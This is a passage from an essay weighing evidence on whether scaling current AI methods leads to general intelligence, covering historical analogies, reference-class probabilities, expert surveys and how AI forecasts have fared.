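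Skalse writes that decision trees can get 45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but can't get 99 per cent. The 45 per cent figure is about right for a random forest, which combines many trees. In 2017 Zhi-Hua Zhou and Ji Feng reported 50 per cent for a random forest and 42 per cent for a fully connected neural network. The network looked less promising on those scores, but networks with other designs have since passed 99 per cent. A mediocre early score evidently doesn't show which family of methods will stop improving.

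*Chess and Go.* Chess programs looked ahead through moves and replies, skipped lines of play that couldn't affect the choice, and judged the final positions with a formula. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250. Even if the program skips as much as possible, looking eight moves ahead means checking roughly

chess: 35⁴ ≈ 1.5 million positions

Go: 250⁴ ≈ 3.9 billion positions

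and nobody could write a good formula for judging Go positions. This example is accurate, and it comes with a mechanism. Sutton counts the same history as a success, because DeepMind's AlphaGo won in 2016 by searching with the help of networks that had learned to judge positions and suggest moves. They are both right. The particular algorithm that won at chess stalled at Go, while the broader family that includes it went on to win.

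Skalse thought convolutional networks could recognise objects in images but seemingly not events in videos. The claim about videos was already doubtful when he wrote it. In 2017 João Carreira and Andrew Zisserman extended convolution across time, and their network recognised the action in 98 per cent of short clips from a standard dataset covering 101 human actions.

The argument generalizes from real cases, but Skalse chose failures, just as Sutton chose successes. He concludes that a technique that has solved one version of a problem "probably will not" solve the general version. To support "probably", he would have to count all the techniques that showed early promise, including convolutional networks, which read handwritten digits in 1989 and won the main image-recognition contest in 2012.

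### The ladder to the moon

Skalse also imagines a scientist who notices that a ladder's height grows in proportion to the material in it, and proposes to reach the moon by building a big enough ladder. Real structures do not scale this way. A uniform column of ordinary structural steel can support its own weight only up to a height of about 3 kilometres. A tower that is thicker at the bottom can go higher, but its base needs ten times the cross-section for every 7.5 kilometres added. The builders would see the material required growing exponentially long before they got near the moon.

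The steel story shows that steady improvement doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. But it is only another analogy for deep learning, because we can't learn from steel what would stop a neural network. Any corresponding limits would have to come from the supply of data, the cost of compute or the irreducible loss.

In his second story, which is closer to history, someone proposes to build AI by writing down more and more facts as logical statements. Scientific American describes a project much like this, Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984 and which now holds more than 25 million statements such as "a daughter is a child". It has not become generally intelligent. But steady growth in the number of statements is much weaker evidence of progress than a steady fall in a model's loss, because the number of statements measures how much work people put in, while loss measures how well the model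 does on text it hasn't seen.

### How the reference class changes the answer

To turn a record into a probability, we need a reference class, which is the set of past cases that we treat as similar to the new one. A simple rule, due to Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After s successes in n cases,

chance of success next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

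The counts below are invented.

| Reference class | What counts as success | Record | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI methods since 1956 | Reaching general intelligence | 0 of 20 | 1/22 ≈ 5% |
| Methods that improved steadily over many orders of magnitude of compute | Reaching human level at their own task | 3 of 4 | 4/6 ≈ 67% |
| Deep learning's past obstacles | Researchers overcame the obstacle | 8 of 10 | 9/12 = 75% |

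The answers range from 5 to 75 per cent, and each can be adjusted. A historian who lists every kind of expert system separately might count 100 methods since 1956 instead of 20, which lowers the first answer to 1 per cent although the history is the same. None of the four methods in the second row reached *general* intelligence, and by that standard the chance is 1/6, or 17 per cent. The third row gives the chance of overcoming one more obstacle. If five remain and all of them matter, the same rule gives a 29 per cent chance of overcoming all five.

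A good reference class covers the same kind of outcome as the question, and its members share whatever caused that outcome. The stalling of early AI methods is weak evidence about a method that learns from data if they stalled because people had to write down all the knowledge by hand, but it may be strong evidence if they stalled because they couldn't cope with unfamiliar situations. It also helps to choose the class before looking at the results.

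By these standards, the first class has the right outcome but mixes methods that failed for very different reasons. The second shares a relevant property but has few members, most of them aimed at narrow tasks. The class of past obstacles is the closest to deep learning, but it suffers from a selection effect: researchers overcome the easy obstacles first, so the remaining ones are likely to be harder than average. None of the three settles the question, so a good estimate would give each some weight, and knowing why a method stalled is more informative than adding another example.

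### What the surveys asked

The survey used in AAAI's report is probably the most cited evidence of expert doubt. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. About a fifth of the survey's 475 respondents were students, and 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475.

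Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the question as one about language models, which is narrower than "current AI approaches". The headline also greatly overstates the answer. Someone who expected general intelligence from deep learning plus one more idea as important as chain of thought could consistently call scaling alone unlikely to work. The result therefore bears on the strong scaling claim but hardly at all on the moderate one.

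On another question, which is closer to the broad claim, 61.8 per cent of those who answered said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is hard to know what this means in practice. A language model that writes and runs a program is using a symbolic tool, but nobody has a way to measure what share of the reasoning that is.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey and questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median answer for when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" was 2047. The survey doesn't mention scaling, and this question covers only when machines will reach that point, so a respondent who expected an entirely new method could give the same date as one who expected scaling to be enough.

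Half the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also reports that the median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance that machines would do every task better or more cheaply by the early 2030s, but only a 5 per cent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. A machine that can do every task can do that job too, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first.

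Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines general intelligence as outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80 per cent gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. Saying that experts expect such a system by 2050 therefore overstates the result, though many people would call a system generally intelligent well before it met this definition.

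An earlier question to the panel asked which of three scenarios would best match reality, but the institute reported the answers as the probability that each scenario would happen. These are different because a scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true. After a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error, the institute agreed to correct its report.

### How the forecasts turned out

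In 2022 the same institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people, some subject experts and some "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to what later happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
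| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The four AI results are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because all four reflect the same improvement in language models.

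The largest forecasting errors have been in mathematics. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about a year after the panel's forecast appeared. Spread evenly over 15 years, the forecast gives only a 4 per cent chance in the first year, though the early proof doesn't make 60 per cent a bad estimate.

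Forecasts made in 2026 have become outdated just as quickly. The spring panel's median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress, but Simon's overestimated it. Long-range forecasts also shift in response to recent events. The median date in Grace and colleagues' surveys hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the fourteen months that included ChatGPT's release. Such a jump means that the respondents had not expected what they saw, but it doesn't show that their new date is right.

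### When expert opinion adds evidence

An expert's opinion adds most when it draws on something the rest of us can't examine, such as unpublished experiments or long experience of which ideas tend to work. A record of accurate forecasts on similar questions would also give it weight, but Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few settled forecasts to check anyone's calibration. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks.

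Expert opinion adds much less when it repeats an argument we can assess ourselves. Stuart Russell, who helped to organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that current methods train large circuits, which have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. Skalse's contrast between programs and circuits raises the same concern, and Russell's version has the same weaknesses. Neither Russell's eminence nor the agreement of several hundred colleagues who know the argument is a reason to count it again.

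Russell also said that ordinary players can easily beat "superhuman" Go programs. "Ordinary" and "easily" are exaggerations, but the claim does add to his argument. In 2023 a strong amateur won 14 of 15 games against a leading program, using a trick that another program had found by searching for flaws. The trick exploited a weakness that years of self-play had not fixed.

People inside the leading companies can see models that outsiders can't, which is a good reason to listen to them. But people who believe in the project are also more likely to work there, and their predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending (Fortune, 2025). Surveys of academics avoid most of that bias but lose the inside knowledge. Sharing that knowledge might not produce agreement, since Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same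 data, often reach very different conclusions.

Suppose someone with no view of the strong claim gave it a 50 per cent chance of being true before seeing the AAAI result. Experts had been underestimating AI for several years, so a sceptical majority in early 2025 might well have occurred even if the claim is true. If, to use invented numbers, that majority was 60 per cent likely if the claim is true and 90 per cent likely if it is false, the result should lower this person's estimate to 40 per cent.
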